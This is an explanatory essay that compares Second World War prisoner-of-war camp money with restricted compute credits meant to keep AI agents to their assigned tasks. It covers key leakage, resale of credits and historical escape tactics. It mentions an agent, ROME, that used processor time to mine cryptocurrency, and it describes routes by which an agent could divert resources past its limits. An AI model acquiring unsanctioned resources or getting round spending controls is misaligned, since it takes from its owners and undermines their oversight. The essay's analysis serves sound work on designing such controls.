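# Prisoner-of-war camp money as a model for restricted compute credits for AI agents

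## How restricted money works and what the comparison claims

During the Second World War, captors paid prisoners of war in camp money, notes or coupons that only the camp canteen accepted and only the camp office would exchange for ordinary cash. One German note, worth one Reichspfennig (a hundredth of a Reichsmark), had its rules printed on it. According to the transcription in Numista, a collectors' catalogue, only prisoners could pay with the note, they could spend it only at designated sales points in the camps and on work details, and only the camp administration's cashier could exchange it for legal tender. According to CatalogIt's *German POW Currency Two Reichsmark*, a museum record, the Germans withheld real money because they feared prisoners would save enough to bribe a guard and pay their way across the country.

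Suppose a company assigns an AI agent to fix a fault in its software and gives the agent a $50 credit that pays only for the AI model calls the repair needs. If the agent switched to another project, the credit should be as useless to it as a camp note was to an escaped prisoner trying to buy a train ticket.

Camp notes and compute credits are both scrip, a substitute for money that only its issuer, or sellers the issuer names, will accept. Whether scrip can keep an AI agent to its sanctioned work is a question about computer systems, but much of the evidence on how well scrip restricts its users comes from prisoners, soldiers and shoppers, who had good reasons to look for ways around the limits.

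### Agents, keys and meters

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools, with little human direction. In the repair job, the model reads the fault report and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents in much the same way, and reserves "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents divide up a job.

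The model usually runs on another company's computers. Each time the agent needs it, the agent's software sends a request, known as a call, through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which one program requests work from another. Each call includes an API key, a long string of characters that the provider's server uses to identify the account to charge. One job can involve many calls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. No human approves each call, so any limit on spending has to be in place beforehand.

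Providers meter model use in tokens, which OpenAI describes as small units of information that its models process and generate. For text, a token is a word or a piece of one. The charge is the number of tokens in each category multiplied by the rate for that category. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. A call in which the model reads 30,000 tokens and writes 2,000 therefore costs 24 cents plus 8 cents, or 32 cents, and a repair that takes a hundred such calls uses up $32 of the $50. (The true figure would probably be lower, since Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million for input that it has kept in a cache from an earlier call.)

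OpenAI also charges for tools. In September 2026 it listed web searches at $10 per thousand and containers, small walled-off computers where an agent can run programs, at between 3 cents and $1.92 for twenty minutes, depending on memory. A customer can also skip the model provider and rent chips by the GPU-hour, which is one hour of a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which most large models run. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put the market price of an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip at $2.80 in March 2026, and on the newer B200 at $3.68 in April.

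A compute credit is a prepaid right to either model calls or processor time. Credit for processor time is much closer to cash than credit for calls on one model, even when the same company sells both at the same price, because a rented processor runs whatever program its user loads. A model provider receives every request and can refuse some. Anthropic, for instance, reroutes many questions on cybersecurity and biology to less capable models.

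### Transfer, purpose and conversion

The rules on the German note combine limits that an issuer could impose separately. A non-transferable credit is valid only when held by the person or agent to whom it was issued. A purpose-bound credit is valid only for named goods, sellers or tasks. A non-convertible credit cannot be exchanged for ordinary money, or can be exchanged only with the issuer's approval.

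Suppose the company buys 100 credits at $1 each and issues them to the repair agent. Only this agent may use the credits, it may spend them only on a coding model, and they can't be refunded. The agent spends 60 as intended. The other 40 can be wasted or misused in quite different ways.

| What happens to the other 40 credits | Transfer | Purpose | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second agent gets the use of them and spends them on the coding model | fails | holds | holds |
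| The repair agent spends them on image generation, because the server does not check | holds | fails | holds |
| The repair agent returns them, and the provider pays out $36 after a 10% fee | holds | holds | fails |

In every row, the leakage (value that reaches a person or use the issuer meant to exclude) starts from the same 40 credits. It does more damage in the last row, where somebody ends up with $36 to spend on anything, than in the first, where the credits still bought only what they were supposed to buy.

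The limits do depend on each other, however. Suppose the owner of the second agent pays $25 for the use of those 40 credits. The provider's no-refund rule is intact, yet the seller has $25 in ordinary money. A ban on conversion binds only the issuer, so the limit on transfer has to prevent sales to anyone else. If that limit fails, the credits can be converted to money as soon as there is a buyer.

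The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, describes a digital version in its *Purpose Bound Money (PBM) Technical Whitepaper* (2023), in which the issuer sets each limit separately. Ordinary digital money is held inside a "wrapper", software that releases it only when certain conditions are met, such as payment to a listed shop before an expiry date. The issuer also decides whether holders can transfer the money. A study grant might be locked to one student, while shoppers could pass a mall voucher along to friends. The shop receives plain money that it can spend on anything, so the restriction ends once the shop is paid, and the scheme depends on which shops are listed. A compute credit never turns back into money in this way when its issuer is also the only seller. The customer paid the provider at the start, so redeeming the credit for model calls releases no money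 to anyone.

Ordinary API credit already resembles camp money in this respect. *ClawCoin* (2026) argues that agents cannot transfer their quotas to one another, that subscriptions cannot be split among delegated subtasks, and that credit with one vendor cannot be spent at another. It proposes a cryptocurrency that anyone can trade, pegged to the cost of running AI models. People building markets among agents therefore want to remove the same restrictions that would make scrip useful to a jailer.

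### Bearer notes and ledger entries

How firmly these limits hold depends on the form the credit takes. A banknote is a bearer instrument, which anyone holding it can spend. A bank balance is a ledger entry, which the bank changes when the right person instructs it to. *Token- or Account-Based?* (New York Fed, 2020) explains the usual distinction by what has to be verified. A café that takes a dollar bill only needs to know that the bill is genuine, while a bank that moves a deposit needs to know who is asking. Notes are therefore open to forgery, and the paper cites a US Treasury estimate of about $70 million in counterfeit dollars in circulation. Ledgers are open to impersonation, as in 2016, when hackers sent instructions in the name of Bangladesh's central bank and moved $81 million out of its account.

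The same economists doubt that the distinction holds in digital systems. Bitcoin fits both definitions because it checks the payer, who must prove they hold a secret key, and the object, by tracing the coin's history to see that nobody has already spent it. For any particular credit, it is more useful to ask what the seller checks at payment and what the issuer can do afterwards.

A camp canteen could check a paper note and see who was presenting it, but the note carried no record of its previous holders. A compute credit is a number in the provider's own records, so the provider can log each use, refuse a charge, set an expiry date or freeze the balance. The agent never possesses the credit, only a means of getting the provider to reduce the balance. The provider therefore has far more control over credits than a camp commandant had over paper notes.

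The API key is the weak point because the balance is recorded in a ledger, but the key that draws on it works like a banknote. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* states that "API keys are bearer credentials." Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* adds that a key is not paired with its owner's identity and that anyone can use it. If an agent copies its key into a message to another program, that program can spend the balance even though the ledger records no transfer. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* states that sharing keys breaches the company's terms of use, but a key still works for a customer who breaks that rule.

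Providers let customers restrict a key. An OpenAI customer can give each key its own permissions and an expiry date, and can have the server reject requests from unlisted network addresses, even if the key is valid. The address restriction protects well against a thief using the key from elsewhere, but much less against the customer's own agent, which works from an approved address whether it is repairing software or doing something else.

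### Why anyone would restrict an agent's credit

The most common reason to restrict agents' compute credits is to control spending. Fortune (2026) reported on a chief executive whose agent ran up a bill of about $1,000 over one weekend. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets. In some, a failed step repeated at a few cents a time until the bill reached thousands of dollars. The collection includes only cases that went wrong, so it shows that the problem recurs across many projects but not how common it is. Monthly caps don't fully prevent it. Microsoft points out that a single run can waste hundreds of calls, none of which looks wrong by itself, without reaching a cap set for a whole team. OpenAI warns that spending may slightly exceed even a strict limit, because enforcement is not instantaneous. But overspending is a matter of how much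 agents spend, so a smaller budget, checked more often, would deal with most of it, and the credit would not need to be scrip.

Theft is a better reason to restrict credits. Someone who obtains a working key can use up the owner's quota, and Anthropic recommends spending limits as a safeguard against both leaked keys and errant scripts. A cap limits how much a thief can take. Limits on transfer and purpose also make stolen credits less valuable, since a credit that pays for one narrow service from one approved machine is hardly worth stealing.

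The last reason is closest to the captors' own. An agent pursuing almost any goal could do more with extra money and computing power, and people who work on AI safety have long worried that capable agents would gather resources nobody had granted them. The worry is no longer purely theoretical, since an agent known as ROME used processor time to mine cryptocurrency. Meanwhile, companies are largely working to give agents more access to money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes products from card networks, payment firms and cryptocurrency companies that let agents spend ordinary money, because being unable to do so is now seen as a serious limitation. An agent with a bank card is in the position of a prisoner with Reichsmarks. Scrip is one way to let agents pay for what they need without giving them ordinary money.

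### The claim

No published work appears to compare camp money with compute credits, so the comparison is an analysis that still needs to be tested. The closest proposal comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents might trade among themselves in their own currencies, which would partly insulate the human economy from a crash among fast-moving machines. It defines permeability as how far events inside and outside the agents' economy can affect each other. Agent currency could be exchangeable for ordinary money, perhaps with humans overseeing the exchanges, which is roughly what the camp cashier did. The proposal is mainly concerned with financial contagion, whereas the camp rules were meant to stop individual prisoners from escaping.

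The idea behind the camp rules, applied to agents, is that an agent whose resources are worthless outside its task cannot use them to acquire other resources. Read literally, that is close to a tautology, since nobody sells anything for what they consider worthless. The difficulty is in making the resources worthless outside the task, because an issuer can decide what its own canteen or server will accept, but not what outsiders will accept. A credit is worthless outside only if no outsider wants it. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about permeability, which they treat as a collective property that no single actor controls.

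A prisoner who could not sell his notes might still sell what he had bought with them. An agent's purchases raise the same problem, because calculations, text and working code are easy to copy and often worth money to somebody. The issuer cannot seal the agent in completely. Tomašev and colleagues observe that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", and the repair agent helps its company only if the repaired software comes out. The claim also does not cover resources that an agent gets without paying, such as a key that somebody left in a public file.

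A weaker version allows for some leakage and requires only that the restriction make diversion expensive. In the example above, 40 credits that had cost $40 fetched $25 from an outsider, a loss of more than a third. That loss might well discourage a petty thief. The discount matters less to an agent seeking computing power, because $25 rents an H100 for almost nine hours at the March 2026 price.

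## Camp money in the Second World War: the rules and the reasons for them

Germany's camp notes were known as *Lagergeld*. EHRI's *German Prisoner of War Camp general issue currency, kriegsgefangenen lagergeld, 1 Reichspfennig*, a museum record, lists seven denominations distributed from 1939 to 1944: 1, 10 and 50 Reichspfennig and 1, 2, 5 and 10 Reichsmark. The High Command of the armed forces issued the notes for the whole camp system, so they did not name individual camps. According to the transcription in Numisquare's *10 reichsmark p o w camps*, the ten-mark note carried the same rules as the one-pfennig note.

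Only prisoners could pay with camp notes, but the notes were transferable among prisoners. Each note had a serial number but no space for a holder's name, and any prisoner who presented one could spend it.

Notes could be accepted or spent only at designated sales points in the camps and on work details (the groups that the Germans sent to work outside the main camp). Read literally, this rule banned payments between prisoners in their huts. Many prisoners gambled with the notes anyway, according to EHRI. Canteen clerks could not tell whether a prisoner had earned a note or won it.

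The clause on exchange for legal tender specified where notes could be exchanged but did not require the camp's cashier to exchange them. Shopkeepers probably needed the cashier more than prisoners did. At least some designated shops seem to have been private businesses, because Army Service Forces' *German Orders*, a US Army translation of instructions from the German High Command, includes an order about "private shops for prisoners of war". A private shopkeeper could restock only by exchanging his notes for ordinary marks. Cashiers were therefore well placed to notice if a shop handed in more notes than its customers could have earned, though it is unclear whether any of them checked.

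The note's text ended with a warning that the authorities would punish breaches, imitations and forgeries. Numista's transcription specifies no penalty. The paper had a watermark, so the High Command took some trouble to prevent forgery even of its smallest note.

None of these rules would have helped much if the canteen sold things useful for escaping, and the High Command discovered what those were item by item. One order in the Army Service Forces translation banned canteens from selling cellophane envelopes and China ink, because prisoners had misused them in escapes. A later order added ordinary ink and coloured pencils, which prisoners had used to dye uniforms, blankets and underwear. Few people listing harmless goods would have thought to exclude coloured pencils. Misuse is even harder to predict when approving services for an AI agent, because a coding model produces only text, but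 that text can be a program for doing almost anything.

### From pay to final settlement

A prisoner got his notes as pay. NZETC's *Prisoners of War*, part of New Zealand's official war history, puts the net rate for most work in Germany at 0.70 Reichsmarks a day, or about 11 old British pence (240 to the pound). According to a footnote, both Germany and Italy paid prisoners in camp canteen coupons instead of local currency. At that rate, a private in Germany who worked 26 days in a month earned 18.20 marks in camp money.

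Officers received pay by rank, without having to work. The New Zealand history gives the German scale in sterling. Every figure converts to a whole number of marks at 15 marks to the pound, the official rate in 1944. The table compares the German rates with the American ones, which come from the National Park Service's *Currency on the World War II Home Front*.

| Prisoner | Held in Germany | Held in the United States |
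|---|---|---|
| Enlisted man, allowance | 7.50 marks a month (Americans only, from November 1943) | $3 a month |
| Enlisted man, most paid work | 0.70 marks a day | 80 cents a day |
| Second lieutenant | 72 marks a month | $20 a month |
| Captain | 96 marks a month | $30 a month |
| Major | 108 marks a month | $40 a month |
| Lieutenant colonel | 120 marks a month | $40 a month |

The German allowance of 7.50 marks was a late concession. The High Command ordered it in return for the $3 a month that the United States was paying every German enlisted prisoner, whether he worked or not. Other Allied soldiers in German hands had to work for their canteen money. Sergeants and corporals were exempt from labour, but the New Zealand history records that they too had to work if they wanted to buy tooth powder or send letters by airmail.

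There was often little to buy. EHRI describes the canteens as so poorly stocked that the notes were essentially worthless. A shortage of goods restricts spending more tightly than any printed rule, but it also removes most of the reason for paying people. All this applies mainly to prisoners from the Western Allies, whom Germany usually treated in line with the Geneva Convention. Germany starved and brutalised its Soviet prisoners, millions of whom died.

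Officers in Italy were paid more, but they had to buy their own food, and prices were rising. Because their money was good only in the camp, they had little defence against the prices there. At the camp at Sulmona, an officer's monthly mess bill rose from 420 lire in August 1941 to 630 lire in January 1942. By then it took 84% of a second lieutenant's pay, which was £10 8s 4d, or 750 lire at the official rate. According to NZETC, many officers went without extra fruit and sweets because they feared that the exorbitant prices would exhaust their pay.

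Money a prisoner did not spend still belonged to him. In Hansard (1944), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a minister explained that under an agreement with Germany, in force from 1 November 1943, a prisoner could ask for any part of his credit balance to be made available in his own country. The German authorities sent the request on lists through the Protecting Power, the neutral state (by then Switzerland) that looked after British interests in Germany, and the British government paid the money in sterling. The prisoners' letters travelled faster than the lists, so relatives were soon asking the War Office about money that had not arrived.

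A prisoner couldn't buy a train ticket in Leipzig with his camp marks, but his family in Leeds could receive 16 pence for each one, and the marks never had to leave Germany. The restriction limited where and when he could use his wages without taking them away from him. Because he could send the full value home, he also had less reason to sell his notes at a discount. The 40 leftover compute credits were sold to an outsider at a discount because the provider gave no refunds. If the provider refunded unused credit to the company that bought it, the company would have no reason to sell, and the agent would still have nothing to spend elsewhere.

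An officer's account could reduce the money available to his family, because any coupons the captor advanced him came out of his pay at home. A British second lieutenant earned £16 a month, and after the Italian advance only about £5 10s was left in his home account to support any dependants. His family could thus lose ordinary pounds while he received coupons that bought overpriced fruit. Britain proposed cutting the advances to between £3 and £5 a month. Germany and Italy were willing to pay British officers less, but wanted their own officers in British camps to keep receiving the full amount.

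### What the Geneva Convention required

The Geneva Convention then in force, the *Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1929, published by the ICRC), required captors to keep these accounts. Under Article 6, captors could take a prisoner's money only on an officer's order and after recording the amount. They had to give him a receipt and credit the sum to his account.

Article 24 required the two sides to agree, at the start of a war, on the most cash that prisoners of each rank could keep. Anything above the limit went into the prisoner's account, and the captor could not convert it into another currency without the prisoner's consent. During captivity, the captor had to provide ways for the prisoner to transfer money to banks or private individuals in his home country, and at the end it had to pay him the balance. The agreement of 1943 put the provision on transfers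 into practice.

Article 12 of the convention also required a canteen in every camp, selling food and ordinary goods at the local market price, with any profits used for the prisoners' benefit. Article 23 entitled officers to the same pay as the captor's officers of equal rank, but no more than their own army paid them. The captor had to pay it in full, monthly if possible, and the officers' country would reimburse the captor after the war. For enlisted men, the convention provided only for wages, which Article 34 left largely to agreements between the two sides.

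These articles neither require nor forbid scrip, so the Geneva Convention did not impose camp money. If anything, Article 24 implied that prisoners would carry some real cash, up to the agreed limit. Captors who paid only in scrip in effect set that limit at zero.

Paying enlisted men's wages in scrip is fairly easy to defend, because Article 34 let the two sides agree on how a working prisoner would get the use of his money. Officers' pay is harder to reconcile with scrip. A lieutenant paid 72 marks in camp notes could buy nothing with them when the canteen was empty, so he had been paid in full only if he could recover the money later.

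### American canteen coupons

Scrip can replace cash only where no cash is left, and the American army began by taking prisoners' cash away. Under the War Department's *Regulations Governing Prisoners of War* (1943), soldiers searched each prisoner individually on capture. The regulations classed money with "any article which may be used to facilitate escape" as something a prisoner could not keep while interned. Camp staff also searched visitors, and prisoners could not take anything directly from them.

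A prisoner's pay went into an account at the US Treasury, where most of it stayed, and he could ask for part of it in coupons. This was more secure than the German arrangement because a prisoner could lose to theft or gambling only the coupons he had already drawn. The account also made fines easy to collect. If a prisoner lost or damaged government property, the army could deduct the cost from his allowance and wages, up to two-thirds of their total in any month.

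The coupons came in numbered booklets with face values from 20 cents to $20, according to CoinsWeekly's *New Book on the Money Used by World War II Prisoners*. Private printers produced them under contract. A 25-cent coupon from a Virginia camp, listed in Numista's *25 Cents Camp Patrick Henry; PoW Camp*, carries the words "NOT GOOD IF DETACHED". The National Park Service reports that only the canteen clerk could tear a coupon out and that many coupons expired after a fixed period.

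An American coupon was void as soon as a prisoner tore it out of its booklet to pay somebody, whereas a German note could pass through twenty hands before it reached the canteen. To settle a debt of 25 cents, a prisoner with American coupons had to hand over the whole booklet or buy something for his creditor at the canteen. The rule against detaching coupons did not stop trade between prisoners, but it made the coupons a poor currency for it. Restricting an API key to approved network addresses relies on the same idea.

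The United States had no national camp currency. Kisch (1963), in *War Prisoner Money and Medals*, an essay written during the war, quotes a War Department statement that each Service Command, one of the army's regional authorities, procured its own coupons and issued them to the camps in its area. A prisoner who moved to another camp could therefore hold coupons that his new canteen did not accept. Under the regulations, his old canteen gave him a credit for his unused coupons, which the new canteen exchanged for its own. The credit covered only coupons "legally acquired". The War Department evidently expected some prisoners to have obtained coupons in other ways, and a transfer gave the canteen a chance to ask a prisoner how he had got his.

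Prisoners could pay only with coupons at the canteen, and they could buy nothing elsewhere without the camp commander's approval. The commander also approved the stock and set the prices, which could not exceed those in local shops. Some limits applied regardless of how many coupons a prisoner had. In camps that allowed beer, for example, the beer could contain no more than 3.2% alcohol, and a prisoner could have no more than a quart in 24 hours. The army ran these canteens separately from the shops for its own soldiers, so a guard who accepted coupons as a bribe would have had to spend them at the prisoners' canteen or have a prisoner spend them for him.

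At the end of the war, each returning prisoner received a check for the balance of his Treasury account and for any coupons he handed in. American coupons could therefore be converted at face value, but only by the issuer and only once the prisoner was going home.

### Why captors issued camp money

There is good evidence that the United States meant camp money to hinder escapes. The War Department's regulations group money with escape equipment, and the National Park Service, drawing on the historian Rundell's 1958 work, says prisoners received no American currency because of the risk of escape.

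The evidence for Germany's reasons is more circumstantial, since the camp notes give the rules but not the reasons for them. Western Michigan University, describing a 1916 page of German camp notes, states that the authorities wanted to leave prisoners less money for bribing guards and supporting escapes, but this is a library's account of an earlier war, not a statement by the captors. The High Command's orders from the Second World War do show how much escapes worried it. Besides banning ink, it had guards on work details take away the prisoners' boots and trousers every night, so it clearly did not expect a lack of cash alone to prevent escapes.

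Kisch gives the same reason, writing that a prisoner with camp money "is left without means in case of escape", and adds an economic one. Countries at war often run short of currency, and paying large numbers of captives in ordinary notes would make the shortage worse. The saving was probably modest for a government fighting a world war. Kisch counts 635,000 Allied prisoners in Germany at the end of the First World War. If each had held ten marks, camp money would have spared the country 6.35 million marks in ordinary notes.

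Camp money also kept prisoners from competing with civilians for goods, which may have mattered more in the Second World War, when those goods were scarce. Prisoners with real marks could have bought whatever was in German shops, whereas prisoners with Lagergeld could buy only what the authorities offered them. Kisch mentions that camp money kept prisoners out of ordinary commerce, but he does not say this was meant to protect civilian supplies. The rules would have been much the same whether the captor wanted to protect supplies or prevent escapes, so the wording of the notes does not show which concern came first.

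Kisch also suspects that the German government in the First World War had noticed collectors' interest in camp money and exported complete sets to earn foreign currency. One catalogue of German camp money from that war lists about 1,360 places and authorities that issued it, and there were thousands of varieties, far more than the camps could have needed. From January 1917 a well-known Amsterdam dealer offered complete sets in its catalogues. Kisch calls his explanation a hypothesis, and he only presumes that the dealer got its stock from the German authorities. The hypothesis fits the Lagergeld of the Second World War badly, because its seven denominations had the same wording and offered collectors little variety.

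Still, the Amsterdam catalogues are an example of outsiders paying for money that was supposed to be worthless outside the camps. The collectors did not care what the notes could buy. If Kisch is right, the best-placed seller was the issuer, which wanted the notes to be useless to an escaper but attractive to a foreign buyer. A company that sells compute credits has a similar conflict of interest when a customer asks for tight restrictions, because credits with more uses are easier to sell.

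## How prisoners got around camp money

Many prisoners had little reason to break the rules on camp money, because they hardly used it. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes the officers' camps in Italy and Germany where Radford had been a prisoner, most holding between 1,200 and 2,500 men. Camp marks circulated there only to settle gambling debts, because the canteen sold few goods. For nearly everything else, prisoners bartered or paid in cigarettes.

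### Cigarettes as currency

The Red Cross supplied the cigarettes and most of the food. Each man received about the same amount of tinned milk, jam, butter, biscuits, beef, chocolate and sugar, and when deliveries were regular he also got 25 or 50 cigarettes a week. Tastes differed, so the prisoners began swapping soon after capture. At first a non-smoker might trade his cigarettes for a friend's chocolate ration. Within about a month, prisoners priced everything in cigarettes instead of in other goods.

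In the permanent camp in Italy, sellers at first walked through the huts calling out offers such as "cheese for seven". Later each hut had a notice board where prisoners listed what they wanted and what they offered. Because everyone could read the boards, prices across the camp moved closer together. Even non-smokers then took cigarettes as payment, because they knew roughly what the cigarettes would buy later.

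A laundryman charged two cigarettes a garment, and a coffee stall owner charged two for a cup of tea, coffee or cocoa. A good pastel portrait cost 30 cigarettes and a shirt about 80. The price of a bread ration rose from seven cigarettes to eight by the night before the next issue, and one man always kept a ration back to sell at that price.

Cigarettes had faults as money, mainly because people smoked them. Prices fell as stocks ran down and jumped when a large delivery arrived. Prisoners also debased the currency by breaking up factory-made cigarettes and rolling thinner ones. They did this because they valued an ounce of pipe tobacco at 25 cigarettes, but an ounce made 30 hand-rolled ones. Buyers and sellers accepted these faults because a cigarette was always worth something to a smoker.

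In the summer of 1944 the prisoners in Radford's camp issued their own scrip, called the Bully Mark after tinned "bully" beef. The prisoners' shop bought food with these notes, and both the shop and the prisoners' restaurant accepted them. Every note was backed by food. A Bully Mark was at first worth one cigarette, and for a short time it looked as if it might replace the cigarette as currency. Then Red Cross supplies halved in August, and prisoners stopped selling the restaurant the foods it needed. The note fell to four-fifths of a cigarette, then lower, until nobody outside the restaurant would take it. The last holders received full value in coffee or prunes. Despite its honest issuer and full backing, the Bully Mark lost its users because, like the official notes, it no longer bought much that they wanted.

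The official money became more useful in early 1945, when Red Cross cigarettes stopped arriving and the prisoners ran out. The few laundries still operating took payment in pounds or Reichsmarks. The pounds were presumably promises to pay after the war.

Camp money was not meant to prevent this trade, which all took place inside the wire. But at Moosburg, a transit camp in Bavaria with up to 50,000 prisoners of many nationalities, some trade extended outside. The Germans confined British and American prisoners to their own compounds, but prisoners could bribe a sentry with a few cigarettes to let one or two men visit the others. The first visitors found that French prisoners paid high prices for coffee extract, which was cheap among the tea-drinking British. Radford later learned that much of this coffee went "over the wire" to black-market cafés in Munich, and that some of the French were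 said to have made substantial sums in Reichsmarks. These were almost certainly ordinary marks, because a café owner had no use for camp notes.

The story is second-hand, and Radford calls it one of the few occasions when the camp's economy had contact with another. Still, it describes how prisoners could get real money without using camp notes. The restrictions on the notes did not apply to the coffee, which the prisoners had received as a gift. For an AI agent, the counterpart of a Red Cross parcel is anything valuable that its owner supplies without charging it to the agent's credit, such as customer records or a login to a paid database. The agent could still trade those even if its credit were perfectly restricted.

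### Bribing guards with coffee

Captors had worried that prisoners with real money would bribe their guards, but prisoners bribed them with goods instead. Episodes & Studies' *Rackets and Resistance*, part of New Zealand's official war history, describes the German regulations as well devised, with few loopholes. It attributes prisoners' success in getting secret radios, cameras and genuine identity papers for forgers to copy to the fact that "the German guards were corrupt." Prisoners bribed them with cigarettes, cocoa, tea, coffee, chocolate and soap from Red Cross parcels. Once a guard had accepted a bribe, the prisoner could blackmail him by threatening to report him.

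The *Camp History of Stalag Luft III*, a British account of a camp for Allied airmen at Sagan, describes how officers there obtained goods from guards. Their escape committee appointed "traders", usually fluent German speakers. A trader would invite a guard to his room for coffee and a cigarette and, if the guard seemed corruptible, ask him for something harmless, such as sketching materials. Later requests were less innocent, but by then the guard had a good deal to lose. The traders kept their contacts apart, so a guard knew which other guards were involved only if he had recommended them.

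These contacts supplied dyes, radio parts, local maps and railway timetables. Hesse, a Luftwaffe corporal, typed travel permits for the committee and introduced it to Dutch workers, who lent their identity cards for copying. The escape organisation paid another German's expenses for a trip to Paris, and he brought back documents from the French underground.

Sergeants and warrant officers in the neighbouring compound had similar goods to offer but got much less for them. Nobody there could order the others to stop trading for their own comfort. According to the *Camp History of Stalag Luft III*, the guards set "fantastically high prices" in chocolate and cigarettes for things like pencils, and laughed when anyone asked for torch batteries or dyes. A few prisoners still obtained useful items through personal friendships. The officers did better because they had put most of the buying in the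 hands of a few people, who could refuse a bad price and threaten a guard who backed out. According to *Episodes & Studies*, at least two other officers' camps also limited barter to selected officers and allowed it only for intelligence or escape equipment.

Red Cross goods may have made better bribes than cash. According to a German security report from August 1943, reproduced in the camp history, British prisoners' parcels consisted largely of goods that had long been scarce in Germany. A guard bribed with marks would still have had to find someone selling coffee. The Germans prevented cash bribes by withholding ordinary money, but they let the parcels through, which left prisoners with something their guards probably wanted more.

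Camp staff tried to restrict the parcels. They punctured tins so that prisoners had to eat the contents soon and could not save them for an escape. This worked much like an expiry date on a credit, but it did not affect cigarettes. At Sagan in 1942, the Germans went further and stopped the parcels altogether to punish escape attempts. That would have removed the food, the currency and the bribes at once, but it breached the Geneva Convention. The Germans relented after a qualified dietician among the prisoners reported to the Red Cross that the men were getting too few calories to stay healthy.

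### Smuggling in real marks

Escapers travelling by train needed German currency because they couldn't buy tickets with coffee. Some of the currency came from Britain. According to National Museums Scotland, MI9, a secret department of British military intelligence, hid money, maps, compasses and false papers in board games, playing cards and gramophone records. It sent these to the camps in the name of invented charities, such as the Prisoners' Leisure Hours Fund. Prisoners used coded letters to request items and confirm their arrival.

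The Germans discovered part of this. After the winter of 1942 they sent gramophone records from Sagan to Berlin for X-rays, found escape aids in a fifth of the first batch, and then allowed no records into the officers' compound for nine months. But they did not search cigarette and tobacco parcels, so the prisoners who sorted the post under guard slipped other parcels into the sacks of cigarettes while somebody distracted the censors. They picked out games parcels and any others that a coded message had told them to expect. The *Camp History of Stalag Luft III* describes the censorship of parcels at Sagan as efficient in theory, but many parcels never reached a censor. Newly captured airmen also brought in some money, and a few got it past the searches by hiding it in their bandages.

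Prisoners at Colditz, the castle where the Germans held persistent escapers, hid large sums of smuggled marks to bribe guards and buy train tickets, according to NOVA's *Nazi Prison Escape*, a website accompanying an American television documentary. The website doesn't give a total.

The three men who escaped from Sagan on 29 October 1943, through a tunnel dug from beneath a wooden vaulting horse, used real marks to reach ports. Eric Williams and Michael Codner bought train tickets to Frankfurt an der Oder at Sagan station, then took a local train to Stettin. They spent several nights in hotels and several afternoons in a cinema before a Danish sailor hid them on his ship. Oliver Philpot, travelling alone, reached Danzig by train about 23 hours after leaving the tunnel and got aboard a Swedish ship. All three returned to Britain.

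Williams and Codner needed more than money. Hotels asked for identity papers, and the two men had to claim to be French draughtsmen on their way to an aircraft factory. But even with forged papers, they would have travelled much more slowly without money for fares. Camp notes could not have paid those fares, so in that narrow sense the restriction worked.

### The airmen's claim for £105,000

In the autumn of 1946, the New Zealand newspaper Chronicle (Levin) carried a *Daily Telegraph* story, *Refund of Moneys Spent*, reporting that between 3,000 and 4,000 air force officers were claiming back £105,000 they had spent in German camps to help the Allies. At first sight, the story seems to show that prisoners had turned camp money into escape funds on a large scale. The officers divided the £105,000 as follows.

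| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| "Escape intelligence" | £45,000 |
| Administration | £40,000 |
| Entertainments and education | £15,000 |
| Extra food | £5,000 |

Most or all of the money was almost certainly camp pay. In Hansard (1946), the air minister John Strachey stated that prisoners at three camps for air force officers had pooled their Geneva Convention pay in communal funds, and that the fund at Stalag Luft III eventually absorbed all of these funds. The *Camp History of Stalag Luft III* adds that a third of each officer's pay went directly into this fund. The amount is also plausible. A third of a second lieutenant's 72 marks was 24 marks a month, or £1 12s at the official rate, so 3,500 officers on that pay would have contributed £105,000 in about nineteen months.

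The prisoners had a claim on the British government because it had docked their salaries at home by whatever the Germans paid them. In Hansard (1982), a defence minister put German camp pay at about a fifth of an officer's full pay. An officer who gave a third of his camp pay to the fund therefore lost about a fifteenth of his salary. Prime Minister Clement Attlee confirmed in Hansard (1947) that the prisoners had used money from the fund to promote escapes, and that the government had decided in October 1946 how much to refund in total. Working out each man's share was taking longer because the records were scanty.

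The £45,000 is the sterling value of pay that officers gave up, under a heading that the newspaper does not explain. It does not mean that escapers had that much in German cash, which would have been 675,000 marks. Prisoners could spend camp pay on escapes in several ways without ever turning it into ordinary money.

Some of it probably went back to the Germans. The fund paid German claims for damage to the barracks, and an MP, in a question to Strachey, referred specifically to damage caused by escape attempts. Prisoners in one compound alone began between sixty and seventy tunnels, and they took boards from their beds to hold up the sand. If the Germans charged the fund for a broken bunk, the prisoners' money had in effect paid for tunnel timber.

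The fund could also pay for goods from outside when the Germans agreed. A German NCO went to Berlin to hire theatre costumes, which the prisoners paid for in camp money from the fund. A costume hirer would have had no use for camp notes, so presumably somebody in the camp administration exchanged them first. The prisoners had to promise not to escape in the costumes, but the approved theatre still provided cover for escape work. Its tailors also made false uniforms and civilian clothes. In June 1943 a prisoner named George Grimson, dressed as a German and pretending to test the telephone wires, got over the fence with a ladder borrowed from the theatre.

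The newspaper mentions bribes to guards, which are harder to explain because guards could not easily have spent camp notes. The fund might have bought goods for guards or repaid officers who gave up their coffee, or a corrupt official might have exchanged notes for real marks. It is unclear whether any of this happened. The newspaper also mentions another possible source of ordinary money, sent by relatives of Allied officers in occupied countries to buy goods that the Germans wanted. The claim is therefore good evidence that camp pay supported escapes, but weak evidence that anyone got around the ban on exchanging it.

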